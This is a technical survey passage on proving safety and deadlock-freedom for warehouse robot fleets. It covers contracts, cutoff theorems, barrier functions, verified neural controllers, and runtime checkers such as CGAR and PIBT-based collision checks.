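One way to extend a proof to a fleet is to give each robot an assume-guarantee contract, which *Correct-by-Construction Design of Contextual Robotic Missions Using Contracts* (2023) defines as a set of assumptions and a set of guarantees, like the *A* ⇒ *G* statements earlier. For a warehouse robot, the assumption might be that every neighbour enters only cells it has reserved, and the guarantee that this robot does the same. A verifier can then check one robot against its contract without modelling the rest of the fleet. If all 100 robots run the same program, one proof covers them all.

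*Co-Design of Topology, Scheduling, and Path Planning in Automated Warehouses* (2023) uses contracts to design warehouses and describes how to compose two components' contracts into one for the system they form. One robot's guarantee can satisfy another's assumption, so the fleet's contract needs only the assumptions that no robot's guarantee satisfies, such as that the map is correct.

Contracts that refer to each other can lead to circular reasoning. Suppose robots A and B stand on either side of an empty cell. A's contract is that if B never enters the cell, A never enters it. B's contract is the same with the names exchanged. Together, the contracts do not prove that the cell stays empty, because each robot's guarantee depends on the other's. If both robots enter at the first step, they collide without breaking either contract, since both assumptions are false.

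The usual remedy is to make each robot's guarantee depend only on earlier steps. A must follow the rule at the first step unconditionally, and at each later step if B has followed it at all earlier steps. B has the same contract with respect to A. If a robot ever broke the rule, there would be a first step at which this happened. Both robots would have followed the rule until then, so the assumption would hold, and the robot that broke the rule would also have broken its contract. A fleet whose robots all meet their contracts therefore never breaks the rule.

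This argument fails if one robot's guarantee for a step depends on what the other robot does in the same step. For example, A and B could both follow the rule "enter only a cell that is empty at the start of the step" and still collide by entering the same empty cell. The contract must also specify which robot goes first, through a reservation or a fixed priority.

Tying guarantees to time doesn't help with progress properties. Suppose each robot guarantees that it will eventually move if the robot ahead of it eventually does. In the ring of four waiting robots, nobody moves, so every assumption is false and every contract holds. A proof of delivery needs at least one robot that can move whatever the others do. The ring has no such robot, but in a one-way aisle with a clear exit, the front robot can always leave, then the one behind it, and so on to the back of the queue.

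A contract also has to cover every machine that can come near the robot. A forklift driven by a person, or a robot still running an older version of the software, is not guaranteed to follow it.

An assumption about how neighbouring robots will move is of little use unless something ensures that they move that way. In *GCBF+*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2024) tested a planner that treated the velocities of each robot's neighbours as constant. The neighbours often changed velocity, and the planner's success rate dropped significantly in all five simulated environments as the number of robots grew.

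### Parameterised verification and the cutoff

Warehouses add robots for busy seasons and remove them for repair, so a proof for exactly 100 robots soon goes out of date. Parameterised verification checks whether a property holds for any number of robots. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) gives the example of checking that two agents are never in a restricted area together. The earlier argument about reserved cells also holds for any number of robots, because no step uses the number 100. Parameterised tools try to find such proofs automatically.

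Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, extended proofs to larger fleets by finding a cutoff. A number *c* is a cutoff for a property if, whenever the property is true with *c* robots, it is also true with every larger number. Checking *c* robots then shows whether the property is true for all fleets of at least that size. For the class of systems they studied, the smallest cutoff is the number of different robots that the property mentions.

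In the example, each robot runs along its own track with a position sensor that can be wrong by one place. It halts when the sensor reads 3 or more, and it should halt between positions 2 and 4. One property requires that whenever a robot has halted, its own state is enough to establish that any other robot is in the goal region. This property mentions two robots, so the cutoff is two. The table shows how much work this saves compared with checking larger fleets directly.

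| Robots | States | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 201 | under 0.1 s |
| 30 | 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 18 s |
| 60 | 3.6 × 10<sup>57</sup> | 868 s |
| 90 | not built | over 1 hour |

The check of two robots proves the property for any number, including the 90 that the ordinary method couldn't handle.

The proof shows that two robots can behave in exactly the same ways on their own as in a larger fleet. The larger fleet adds no new behavior for the pair, because the other robots never influence them. It also prevents none of the pair's behavior, because the extra robots can copy the first robot's moves without delaying any robot.

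That argument needs strict conditions. All robots run the same program and begin in the same state. A robot's next state depends only on its own action, and each action either belongs to one robot or is a step that all robots take together. A robot can always do nothing. The property must concern all possible runs, and it can't use the operator "next", because "next" makes it possible to count the robots, which makes the problem undecidable. Kouvaros and Lomuscio point out that no algorithm solves the problem without some restrictions.

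Robots on a shared warehouse floor don't meet these conditions. They can't all begin in the same state, since that would put them in the same cell, and whether a robot can move forward depends on whether another is in the way. Applying the rule anyway would miss the deadlock in the ring of four. The deadlock property mentions only one robot, so the cutoff would be one, and a single robot can't form a ring.

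Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell (2024), in *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, extended the approach to agents that perceive their surroundings through a neural network, while an ordinary program determines which actions are available. They keep the agents that the property mentions and replace the rest with a single abstract agent. This abstract agent records which states are occupied but not by how many agents, so it can stand for any number of them. A property about every run is true for all group sizes if and only if it is true for the mentioned agents both alone and together with the abstract agent.

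Under this method, an agent can detect which actions the group took in a step, but not who took them or how many agents did. This rules out a simple reservation scheme, because a robot that requests cell 12 detects the same thing whether or not another robot also requests it. The method also covers only a limited number of steps, because Akintunde and colleagues had shown that the unlimited problem is undecidable even for one agent.

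Kouvaros and colleagues tested the method on a game in which agents guard a colony. Guarding costs an agent health, resting restores it, and everyone loses health if nobody guards. The network has one input and eight hidden units, a quarter as many as the Turtlebot networks in the 2022 study. The tool showed that two agents can be alive after three, four or five steps only if the colony has at least three agents. Direct checks of six agents timed out after an hour for four and five steps, and so did some checks with the abstract agent. The theory covers any number of agents, but the tool has so far handled only a very small network in a game without a map.

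### Barrier functions

A barrier function suits robots that move continuously rather than from cell to cell. It expresses a robot's safety margin as a single number, *h*, which it computes from the robot's state and the neighbours it can sense. The decentralised form gives each robot its own *h*, which must meet three conditions:

- **Start:** *h* ≥ 0 in every permitted starting state.
- **Danger:** *h* < 0 in every dangerous state.
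- **Rate:** wherever *h* ≥ 0, its rate of change satisfies d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*λh*, where *λ* is a positive constant.

The rate condition lets the margin *h* shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, and not at all at *h* = 0. A robot that starts with a margin of *h*(0) therefore has at least *h*(0)*e*<sup>−*λt*</sup> left after *t* seconds. That number is never negative, so the robot never reaches a dangerous state.

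Suppose two robots face each other in an aisle and must stay at least one metre apart. If *d* is the distance between them in metres, let *h* = *d* − 1, and let *λ* be 0.5 per second. The rate condition then limits how fast the gap may close:

| Gap *d* | Margin *h* | Fastest permitted closing speed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 2 | 1 m/s |
| 2 m | 1 | 0.5 m/s |
| 1.2 m | 0.2 | 0.1 m/s |
| 1 m | 0 | 0 |

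If the robots start three metres apart and always approach each other at the fastest permitted speed, they are still 1.3 centimetres outside the limit after ten seconds.

Neither robot controls the closing speed alone, so they need a contract that divides the rate condition between them. In a hand-designed contract that Zhang, So and colleagues used for comparison, each robot takes half of the condition. At a gap of three metres, each may approach at up to 0.5 metres per second, which keeps the closing speed within the full limit of 1 metre per second. A robot approaching an obstacle has to meet the whole condition itself.

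The function also has to allow for braking. A robot travelling at 2 metres per second that can slow down by 1 metre per second every second needs 2 metres to stop. If it is 1.5 metres from a parked robot, *d* − 1 is positive, but no command can keep it out of danger. Subtracting the stopping distance from *h* makes *h* negative in that state. For robots with more complicated motion, a suitable function is hard to find by hand, so researchers train networks to represent it.

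The choice of *λ* affects performance as well as safety. When Zhang, So and colleagues set their equivalent of *λ* to 0.01, the robots stayed too far apart, so fewer reached their goals. At 100, the margin could shrink so fast that robots with limited acceleration collided more often.

Each robot's function needs only nearby robots as inputs. *Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions* (2025) defines the fleet as safe at a given moment if and only if every robot's neighbourhood is safe. This definition covers collisions because two colliding robots are always neighbours. The size of each proof then depends on the number of neighbours rather than the size of the fleet.

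### The 2025 study of verified neural controllers

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe their method as "providing a verified safety guarantee" in *Learning Verified Safe Neural Network Controllers for Multi-Agent Path Finding*, presented at AAAI, a leading AI conference. They train one network to steer and another to serve as the barrier function. Their experiments used drones that fly into formation, not warehouse robots.

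All drones share the same two networks. Training penalizes violating any of the three barrier conditions at sampled states, departing from a conventional controller's commands, and heading away from the goals. Zhang, Li and colleagues trained the networks with 8 drones on a map with randomly placed obstacles, then tested them with 4 to 1,024 drones on the same kind of map, a crossroads and a street layout.

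The researchers then use a verifier to improve the barrier network. The network is too complicated for the verifier, so they train a smaller network to imitate it and check the smaller one with Marabou, the solver from the Turtlebot study. If Marabou finds states for which the smaller network gives *h* the wrong sign, they use those states to retrain the original, then repeat the process.

With 32 drones, this retraining raised the safety rate to 0.99 on all three maps, compared with 0.90 or 0.91 without it. After five rounds at the best setting, the safety rate was 0.998 when the verifier found the counterexamples and 0.968 when random sampling did. A solver can find rare errors that random samples miss. The researchers work out the correct sign for each counterexample from the drones' positions, so it is correct training data for the original network even if only the copy made the mistake.

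The safety rate is the average share of time steps that a drone spends outside its dangerous set. This set includes a margin around each drone and obstacle, so a drone inside it may not have hit anything. On the random map, a run with 32 drones took 75 steps, which gives 2,400 drone positions. At a safety rate of 0.99, about 24 of those positions are in the dangerous set. None would be if the networks in use met all three barrier conditions, so the test results are evidence against a full guarantee for the deployed controller.

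The reason is that Marabou checked a copy of the network that matches the original poorly. Zhang, Li and colleagues ran both networks on 100 random states and recorded which states each one got wrong under the safety constraints. The best copy, with layers of 64 and 32 units, had an F1 score of 0.69, where 1 means that both networks fail on exactly the same states. At 0.69, for every 100 states on which both fail, there are about 90 on which only one does. Doubling the size of both layers reduced the score to 0.31.

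Even a perfect copy would leave a gap, because the properties that Marabou checked omit the rate condition, which is the only condition that connects the barrier function to the controller's actions. The checked properties require *h* to be non-negative in starting states and in states well clear of danger, and negative in dangerous states. In the aisle example, *h* = *d* − 1 has the correct sign everywhere even if both robots drive at each other at full speed.

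The rate condition would also be difficult to add. Checking it requires equations for how a drone responds to commands, which the method assumes are unknown. Training estimates the rate of change from the difference between successive time steps, which is enough to calculate a penalty but not to prove that the condition holds.

Zhang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that checking a copy may lose some rigour and "could potentially weaken the safety guarantees for the controller", and that their simulation uses a basic model of drone motion. They don't list the missing rate condition as a limitation, although it is more serious because a better copy wouldn't fix it.

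Newer tools may make the copy unnecessary. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) replaces the solver with linear bounds like those in the previous section, and can verify larger barrier networks than leading solver-based methods.

### Graph-based barrier functions

A robot's neighbours change as it moves, so a learned barrier function has to accept a varying number of them, which graph networks can do. *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (2023) introduced a graph-based barrier function with a safety theorem for a given number of robots. The 2024 version, GCBF+, has a safety theorem that covers any number of robots.

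The theorem requires a function *h* that meets the rate condition for every robot in every state and is never positive when a robot is in danger. A robot at the edge of another's sensing range must also have no effect on the other's *h*. Otherwise *h* could jump when a neighbour came into range, and a robot could instantly go from safe to unsafe. The proof uses the same reasoning over time as the contracts above. Every robot starts with a non-negative *h*, which stays non-negative until some robot's set of neighbours changes. Since *h* doesn't jump at the change, the same argument then applies until the next one.

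The theorem applies to a function that meets these requirements, but nobody has shown that the trained network meets them. Zhang, So and colleagues say that verifying their learned networks is "difficult, if not impossible". They support the requirement about sensing range with measurements from sample runs, in which a neighbour's weight approached zero near the edge of that range. The formula that computes these weights never gives exactly zero, so the network meets the requirement only approximately.

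After training with eight robots, the researchers simulated up to 1,024 and reported a safety rate of over 80 percent with more than 1,000. This rate is the share of robots that never collide during a run, so it isn't comparable with the 0.99 in the drone study. At 80 percent, about 200 of 1,024 robots collide at least once. The results were better in two larger environments with 128 obstacles, where more than 98 percent of 1,024 robots reached their goals without colliding. The researchers also flew up to eight real drones, and six of them swapped places in 32 trials without a collision.

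GCBF+ relies on a conventional controller to reach the goals, and that controller can't resolve deadlocks. In simulation, fewer robots reached their goals as the space became more crowded. Even a fully verified barrier function would not prove that robots complete their deliveries.

In *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026) come closer to a proof about the trained networks. Their verifier checks the rate condition as well as the sign of *h*, one robot at a time, with the states of its neighbours as inputs. If it finds a counterexample, they retrain the networks and check again until none remain. They check progress with a second function, which must keep decreasing until the robot reaches its goal. They applied the method to four simulated robots that move in formation past three obstacles, and to a line of vehicles with one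 leader and three followers.

The verifier works with a neural model of the robot's motion, so the conditions include an allowance for the model's error. Zhou and colleagues set this allowance from the largest error at points on a grid. The error could be larger between those points, and then the proof wouldn't apply to the real robot.

They also present a theorem for transferring a proof from a small system to a large one without repeating the verification. The two systems must have the same dynamics and the same pattern of neighbours. But the theorem, as stated, matches each robot in the new system with a different robot in the verified one, so the new system can't have more robots. The theorem therefore can't extend a proof for four robots to 100. A version that matched many robots to one might work, but it would need its own proof.

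| Method | Trained with | Tested with | Trained networks proved safe for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Li and colleagues | 8 drones | up to 1,024 simulated drones | no number of drones |
| Zhang, So and colleagues | 8 robots | up to 1,024 simulated robots, 8 real drones | no number of robots |
| Zhou and colleagues | 4 robots | 4 simulated robots | 4 robots, if the error allowance is large enough |

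### Telling "tested at 1,000" from "proved for 1,000"

A single collision affects a statistical safety claim differently from a proof. If a supplier reports that 99 percent of robots stayed safe in tests with 1,000 robots, one more collision slightly lowers the percentage. A collision in a fleet of 1,000 that was proved safe means that the proof contains an error or that an assumption was false, and someone has to find out which.

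Even a test record with no failures supports only a statistical claim, not a proof. Zhang, Li and colleagues had no collisions in 20 outdoor simulation runs with ten drones. By the sampling formula in the previous section, this shows with 95 percent confidence only that at least 86 percent of such runs are free of collisions.

If the supplier does claim a proof, a buyer can ask for three documents:

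- **The verifier's result for the deployed network.** It should identify the exact file of weights on the robots. A result for a smaller copy counts only with a proven limit on how far the two can differ.
- **The list of properties checked.** At least one of them must involve the controller and the robot's motion. For a barrier function, this is the rate condition.
- **The argument that leads from one robot, or a few, to 1,000.** This could be a set of contracts with a safe start, a cutoff theorem or a barrier theorem. The buyer should check its conditions against the site, such as identical robots, a maximum number of neighbours, or no other vehicles on the floor.

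The argument in GCBF+ covers 1,000 robots, but it lacks a verifier's result for the network. The 2026 method has such a result, but no valid argument for extending it beyond four robots. The reserved-cells argument doesn't need a verifier's result for the network, because it holds whatever the network proposes. Under the assumptions listed earlier, and if the program that enforces the reservations is correct, it covers 1,000 robots on the competition's larger warehouse map, and also the full 8,000 used there.

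## Proving a checker around an unverified planner

The reserved-cells argument holds for any fleet and any network because the proof concerns only a short, fixed program that checks every move before a robot makes it. This program, called a runtime checker, shield or safety filter, blocks or replaces any proposed action that would break a stated condition. If the checker is sound, the operator does not need to verify the planner for safety.

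### The Simplex architecture

The idea is older than learned planners. Lui Sha described it in 2001 in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, and engineers call it the Simplex architecture. A complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify runs most of the time, and a simpler, verified controller can replace it. Decision logic lets the complex controller act only while the simple one could still take over safely.

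Before each action, the checker therefore has to confirm that the fallback will still work afterwards. If it rejects a command only when the robot is already within its stopping distance of an obstacle, no safe command is left to replace it.

The size of the network no longer matters for safety, because the checker never analyses the network's arithmetic. It receives a proposal, such as "robot 7 to cell 12", and compares it with the positions and reservations of the other robots. The proof covers every proposal any planner could make, so the same proof applies to the Turtlebot networks with 483 parameters and to a DeepFleet model with 900 million, and it remains valid after retraining.

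Safety then depends on the checker's code, the data it uses, and a fallback that exists in every situation. On a grid where all robots move in step, the fallback against collisions is simply for every robot to wait, but a fallback that also gets orders delivered is much harder to find.

Even correct code can approve an unsafe path if its data is wrong. *Real-Time Multi-Robot Motion Planning with Safe-Interval Search and Learning-Guided Repair* (Kumar, Predeck and colleagues) describes an Amazon planner in which a small learned model only picks which robots to replan, three at a time by default. A conventional search then looks for new paths that avoid the places and times other robots have reserved, and if it fails, the program restores the old plan. But the program releases a robot's goal cell about 15 steps after the robot arrives, on the assumption that the robot has left the grid for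 a workstation or chute. If the robot stays longer, the reservation table shows its cell as free, and the search can send another robot through it.

### Swept volumes and the way back

Eder and colleagues at the warehouse automation company KNAPP, MIT, Columbia University and the University of British Columbia built their industrial warehouse program, Core-Graph-Anchored Routing (CGAR), on the Simplex pattern. Its simulated robots drive along irregular lanes, turn on the spot, dock sideways at storage columns and rise to the shelves. They start and finish their motions at different times, so the proof can't rely on a common time step.

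One layer of CGAR proposes motions, using rules of thumb that keep traffic flowing. A separate safety layer decides which proposals the robots carry out.

The safety layer uses swept volumes to rule out collisions. A path's swept volume is all the space the robot's body passes through along it, including the space its corners swing through in a turn. CGAR commits a robot to a path only if the path's volume doesn't overlap the volume of any other path in progress or the body of any robot standing still. Two robots then can't collide, however slowly either one moves, because each stays inside its own volume. This is stronger than the reserved-cells argument, which holds only if every crossing finishes within one step. But the whole volume stays closed to other robots until the robot finishes the path, which is a good reason to keep paths short.

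CGAR rules out deadlock by using parking positions called core nodes. At start-up, it chooses these positions so that robots can stand in them without touching, and connects them with fixed paths. It needs at least one more core node than there are robots. On one test layout with 16 robots, it used 17 core nodes.

CGAR also always keeps a recovery plan, a sequence of moves that returns every robot to a core node after the motions in progress end. Before committing new paths, CGAR searches for a recovery plan that starts from where those paths would leave the robots, and checks the plan by simulating every step. If the search finds no plan within its limits, CGAR drops some of the proposed paths and tries again. A collision-free move can still fail this test, for example by boxing in several robots so that none can move first.

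A recovery plan shows that the fleet can untangle itself, but not that any order arrives. CGAR therefore gives each new goal a numbered ticket and watches the oldest one. If that goal is still open *D* seconds after becoming the oldest, CGAR pauses normal routing and works through a fallback:

1. All robots finish the motions they have started.
2. They follow the recovery plan back to the core nodes.
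3. The robot with the oldest goal moves from core node to core node until it reaches one next to its goal, while other robots shift out of its way.
4. It drives to the goal, does its job there, and keeps the path back to the core node as the new recovery plan.

### Three robots on four positions

The third step works like a sliding puzzle, in which one empty space is enough to rearrange all the tiles. Suppose four core nodes form a one-way loop from A to B to C to D and back to A. Robots 1, 2 and 3 stand at A, B and C, and D is empty. Robot 1 has the oldest goal, which it can reach from C.

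| Move | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | empty |
| Robot 3 moves to D | 1 | 2 | empty | 3 |
| Robot 2 moves to C | 1 | empty | 2 | 3 |
| Robot 1 moves to B | empty | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot 3 moves to A | 3 | 1 | 2 | empty |
| Robot 2 moves to D | 3 | 1 | empty | 2 |
| Robot 1 moves to C | 3 | empty | 1 | 2 |

Before robot 1 advances one node, the robots between it and the empty node each move up one node, starting with the robot next to the empty node. With *n* robots, advancing robot 1 by one node takes at most *n* moves in total, which is three here. Only one robot moves at a time, always into an empty node, so no move can cause a collision.

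A fourth robot would fill the loop, and no robot could move first, as in the ring of four waiting robots. The layout of the nodes also matters. If the four nodes were in a row, a robot at the end could leave only through its neighbour's position, so a neighbour that needed the end position could never reach it.

### The theorem and its assumptions

The proof needs eight conditions. CGAR checks the five marked K at start-up and can't run on a map that fails any of them. All six warehouses in the study passed. The three marked E are assumptions about the robots and the site.

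| Condition | In words |
|---|---|
| K1, separation | Robots standing at different core nodes don't overlap |
| K2, clear paths | The path between two core nodes doesn't touch any third core node |
| K3, connectivity | A robot can get from any core node to any other |
| K4, vacancy | There are more core nodes than robots |
| K5, room to advance | If a robot is to advance from node *u* to node *v*, at least *n* core nodes are reachable from *v* without passing through *u* |
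| E1, finite motions | Every motion or service that starts also finishes |
| E2, recoverable start | The robots start without overlapping and have a recovery plan |
| E3, service coverage | For every goal, there is a core node from which a robot can reach the goal and return without touching another core node |

K5 ensures there is always an empty node to shift towards. While one robot stands at *u*, at most *n* − 1 others can occupy the *n* nodes reachable from *v*, so at least one is empty. In the loop of four, removing any node leaves three in a line, which is exactly enough for three robots.

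Under these conditions, Eder and colleagues prove that no two robots ever collide, that a recovery plan exists at every decision, and that the robots complete every accepted goal in finite time unless the dispatcher withdraws or replaces it. The completion proof relies on new goals getting higher ticket numbers. At most *n* − 1 older goals can therefore be ahead of any given one, and the fallback finishes each of them if normal routing doesn't.

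The guaranteed finite time can still be very long. With 65 robots and the minimum of 66 core nodes, the third step of the fallback could take up to 65 × 65 = 4,225 moves, made one at a time. At ten seconds per move, that is almost 12 hours for a single goal. In the simulations of a fleet this size, each robot completed about 12 orders an hour, so the guarantee protects against permanent deadlock but doesn't help predict delivery times.

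E3 is not quite true in two of the six warehouses. At 16 storage points in the largest one and five in the smallest, a robot can get in and out only if one or two additional core nodes are empty. Eder and colleagues mention this in a footnote and say the argument still works if the fallback empties those nodes first. K4 may not provide enough space for that. With only one more core node than robots, a single node is empty while the robot waits to enter, so a storage point that needs two empty nodes requires a larger core graph. The study's main result comes from the largest warehouse, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover every possible goal in that test.

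### Results in six simulated warehouses

The researchers compared CGAR with KNAPP's own planner in simulations of six real warehouses, with eight two-hour trials on each map.

| Warehouse | Robots | KNAPP's planner, orders per hour | CGAR, orders per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 488 | 775 |
| 2 | 17 | 127 (not tuned) | 279 |
| 3 | 8 | 18 (not tuned) | 135 |
| 4 | 19 | 80 (not tuned) | 269 |
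| 5 | 13 | 28 (not tuned) | 191 |
| 6 | 32 | 257 (not tuned) | 305 |

KNAPP's planner needs manual tuning for each floor plan, and KNAPP had tuned it only for the first warehouse. Therefore, only the 58.9 percent gain there comes from a fair comparison. The results on the other maps mainly show that CGAR works without tuning.

Orders came in at about 1,800 an hour, more than twice as many as either planner could handle, so most orders in the first warehouse were unfinished when the simulation ended. The theorem doesn't cover an order until the dispatcher gives it to a robot as a goal.

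A strict safety layer can eliminate nearly all of a fleet's throughput. The first version of CGAR enforced its progress guarantee by moving robots almost one at a time, and completed close to zero orders. Allowing robots to move simultaneously, as long as a way back to the core nodes remained, raised throughput to about 350 orders an hour. Most of the later gains came from better proposals and order assignment. For example, robots stopped taking detours around lanes that were about to clear.

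### Putting a neural network under the same checker

AI coding agents wrote CGAR over about 178 hours of development, at a cost of roughly $4,800. CGAR runs no neural network when it operates, but its safety layer could check paths proposed by one. The rules of thumb in the proposing layer only affect which paths the robots propose and in what order, and the proof doesn't use them. A network that ranked the candidate paths or suggested its own could therefore replace those rules without affecting the theorem.

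Eder and colleagues didn't test this, so their results can't be used to estimate how many orders such a fleet would deliver. A network might propose paths that the safety layer usually rejects, or paths that pass every check but achieve nothing, such as shuttling between two positions. In either case, the robots would still complete their goals, but many only after the deadline passed and the slow fallback took over. The theorem also doesn't account for computing time, so a real system would need to cut the network off if it took too long.

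The proof also assumes that the safety layer's checks are implemented correctly. This is a significant gap, because Eder and colleagues describe code written this way as monolithic and hard for developers to audit. A mistake in the overlap test could let two robots collide without contradicting the theorem. But only part of the program has to be correct. The search for a recovery plan may contain errors, as long as the simulation that checks each plan does not. An independent team could rewrite the overlap test and the plan check and verify those separately.

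The model doesn't include people. The checks only compare robots with other robots, so the scanner and brakes have to protect anyone standing in a lane.

A breakdown violates E1. A robot that stops halfway along its path is still inside its swept volume, so the checker keeps other robots away from it. But the fallback begins by waiting for all motions to finish, so once it starts, one broken robot can hold up the entire fleet until somebody intervenes. CGAR also stops with an error if the fallback can't construct its next step, which is safer than going back to unproved routing but leaves the orders undelivered.

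### Collision checks in learned fleet planners

Checkers are already standard in research on learned routing, mostly in simpler forms that prevent collisions without guaranteeing progress. The usual network takes the area around one robot as input and outputs a probability for moving in each of four directions and for waiting. Robots choose at the same time, so two may choose the same cell.

In older systems, the checker freezes the robots involved, which can cause permanent deadlock. Suppose two robots propose to enter the same empty cell and the checker makes both wait. If the other robots are waiting too, nothing has changed at the next step. A network without memory or randomness then receives the same inputs and makes the same proposals, so the checker vetoes them at every step.

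*Improving Learnt Local MAPF Policies with Heuristic Search* (Veerapaneni, Wang and colleagues, 2024) replaces freezing with a check based on PIBT (priority inheritance with backtracking), the fast rule-based planner mentioned earlier. The robot with the highest priority tries its top-ranked move first. If another robot occupies that cell, that robot inherits the priority and chooses next. If it has nowhere to go, the first robot tries its second choice. The check ranks each robot's moves by the network's probabilities, whereas ordinary PIBT uses distance to the goal.

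The tests of both checks used the same trained network, MAGAT, without retraining it. The map was 32 by 32 cells with about half as many obstacles as the running example. A trial succeeded if every robot reached its goal and all of them could rest there.

| Robots | Network with freezing | Network with PIBT check | PIBT without a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 100% | 98% |
| 100 | 42% | 97% | 98% |
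| 200 | 0% | 59% | 83% |
| 300 | not reported | 0% | 55% |

The new check made a large difference and added almost no computing time. A fast implementation took 0.05 milliseconds for 200 robots. But once the map became crowded, the rules did better alone than with the network's advice (last column). The network's main benefit was slightly shorter paths with 100 robots, and with 200 its paths were longer.

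The PIBT check doesn't guarantee that robots arrive. Veerapaneni, Wang and colleagues noticed pairs of robots moving back and forth between the same few positions, particularly when the check always tried the network's actions in order of probability. Choosing the order partly at random made this less common. *Decentralized Master-Mind*, a 2026 paper on learned routing, deals with repetition more directly. When its program detects that the fleet is about to return to an earlier arrangement, it temporarily blocks one of the actions responsible and requests a different step.

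Full completeness, meaning that the planner finds a solution whenever one exists, requires a search through arrangements of the whole fleet. Veerapaneni, Wang and colleagues added such a search, LaCAM, which backtracks out of dead ends and would eventually try every arrangement. With 100 robots in the running example there are about 10<sup>289</sup> placements, so the guarantee is of little practical use. With 300 robots, MAGAT with LaCAM solved no trials within the time limit unless the program also ranked moves mainly by distance to the goal.

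The PIBT check also relies more on timing than the reserved-cells rule does, because it lets a robot enter a cell that another robot is leaving in the same step. This is efficient and even allows four robots in a ring to all move forward at once. But if the robot in front is late, the one behind can run into it, so a real fleet needs another mechanism to keep the robots in order.

The largest tests of this check used 10,000 simulated robots. *Deploying Ten Thousand Robots* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) combined the check with a network that takes in an 11 by 11 window and exchanges information with nearby robots. On the competition's warehouse map, this system reached 42.2 goals per step, compared with 19.4 for plain PIBT. Much of that gain came from fixed preferred directions, like one-way streets. PIBT with the same preferred directions reached 39.3, so the network added about 7 percent.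 The paper also reports a test with ten real robots in a mock-up warehouse, where cameras tracked their positions and a separate program corrected for late arrivals.

### Shielding only where the network is unsafe

For a single robot among obstacles, a checker may take much longer to run than the network it checks. Corsi and colleagues measured this in 2024 on the five navigation networks that had no collisions in 100 trials but failed formal verification. Their shield, generated automatically from temporal-logic requirements, prevented every collision in the experiment. It changed only 5 to 11 percent of the robot's actions, but running it at every step made computation 31 to 40 times slower than with the network alone.

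Verification-guided shielding reduces the time spent running the shield by identifying in advance where the network could act unsafely. Random sampling first divides the input space into regions that look safe and regions that contain violations. A formal verifier then checks every region that looks safe and reclassifies as unsafe any in which it finds a counterexample. This leaves tens of thousands of small unsafe regions, so another program merges them into fewer, larger ones. During operation, the shield runs only when the current input is in an unsafe region. Merging may add some safe inputs to these regions, which can make the shield run unnecessarily, but every unsafe input remains covered.

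On the five networks, the shield was then active 29 to 45 percent of the time, and the slowdown fell to a factor of between 13 and 21. On a second task, in which a robot navigates by its sensors without a map, the slowdown fell from a factor of about 4.5 to between 1.5 and 3.6. But the researchers skipped formal verification on that task to save time, so the regions without a shield have only a statistical guarantee.

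Whether the time saved matters depends on the robot. If a small network takes a tenth of a millisecond to make a decision, a 40-fold slowdown raises this to 4 milliseconds, which is still easily fast enough for a robot that makes five decisions a second. The method also loses the main advantage of a checker, which is that the size of the network does not matter. Verifying each of these small networks took about one and a half to two hours, and an operator has to repeat the verification after each retraining. Verification-guided shielding is therefore most useful when the shield is slow, the network is small and its weights rarely change.

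### Replanning with a certificate

A checker can also compare whole plans instead of single moves. In *Certificate-Driven Closed-Loop Multi-Agent Path Finding with Inheritable Factorization*, Li, Zhang and Zardini (2026) store a complete, collision-free plan that takes every robot to its goal, which they call a certificate. At each step the planner may look for a better plan, but a new plan replaces the certificate only if it is also complete and collision-free and has a lower total cost. The robots then carry out the first step of the current certificate.

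The cost of a plan is the total number of steps that the robots spend away from their goals. Suppose three robots have 12, 9 and 7 steps left, for a cost of 28. After each robot takes one step, the remaining cost is 25. The checker would then accept a new plan with a cost of 24 and reject one with a cost of 26.

This rule ensures that every robot arrives. As long as any robot is away from its goal, the cost falls by at least one at each step. The cost is a whole number and can't go below zero, so it reaches zero within 28 steps. The proof gives a deadline, which CGAR's theorem does not. A robot may still arrive later than under the original plan, because a new plan can delay one robot if it saves more time for the others.

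The proof assumes that each robot has a single, fixed goal and carries out every move perfectly. In a working warehouse, each new goal adds to the total cost, which may never reach zero. CGAR avoids this problem by tracking the oldest goal instead of the total. Li, Zhang and Zardini suggest that certificates could connect learned planners to proved ones, since the rule for accepting a plan doesn't depend on where the plan came from. However, they tested only conventional search. A network that proposes single moves would also need a second planner to extend each proposal into a full plan before the checker could compare costs.

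### Training with or without the checker

A checker changes what the robots do, so a network trained without one learns under different conditions from those it will operate in. It may learn to keep robots far apart because collisions were penalized in training, although the checker would have prevented them. It may also never learn what to do after the checker rejects an action.

Veerapaneni, Jakobsson and colleagues (2024), in *Work Smarter Not Harder*, left the PIBT check out of training because it would have slowed training considerably. They trained the network for minutes to imitate a conventional planner, then added the check. This worked better than a leading learned planner with a weaker check, and a hundred times more training data did not improve it further. They conclude that the check "significantly changes the learning problem". Once a separate program handles collisions in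 the next step, a network is more useful if it learns to plan further ahead.

To gather training data, Jiang, Wang and colleagues ran the network and the check together to draft a plan for the next 15 steps, then improved the draft with a conventional search. They trained the network on the first move of the improved plan. The network therefore learned from situations that the checked system encounters.

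*Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding with Shared Spatial Fields* (Choe, 2026) provides some evidence that training with a checker can matter more than having a sophisticated one. Choe's planner doesn't use PIBT. Instead, the simulator cancels conflicting moves in both training and testing, and the network learns from the number of goals the fleet completes. With 10,000 robots on the warehouse map, the fleet completed 42.3 goals per step, about the same as with Jiang, Wang and colleagues' system in the same tests. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training with the checker, because Choe's planner also includes a step that spreads robots across the available cells before they choose. The cancelling rules are also part of the simulator, so a real fleet would need a program to enforce them, and that program would be the part to verify.

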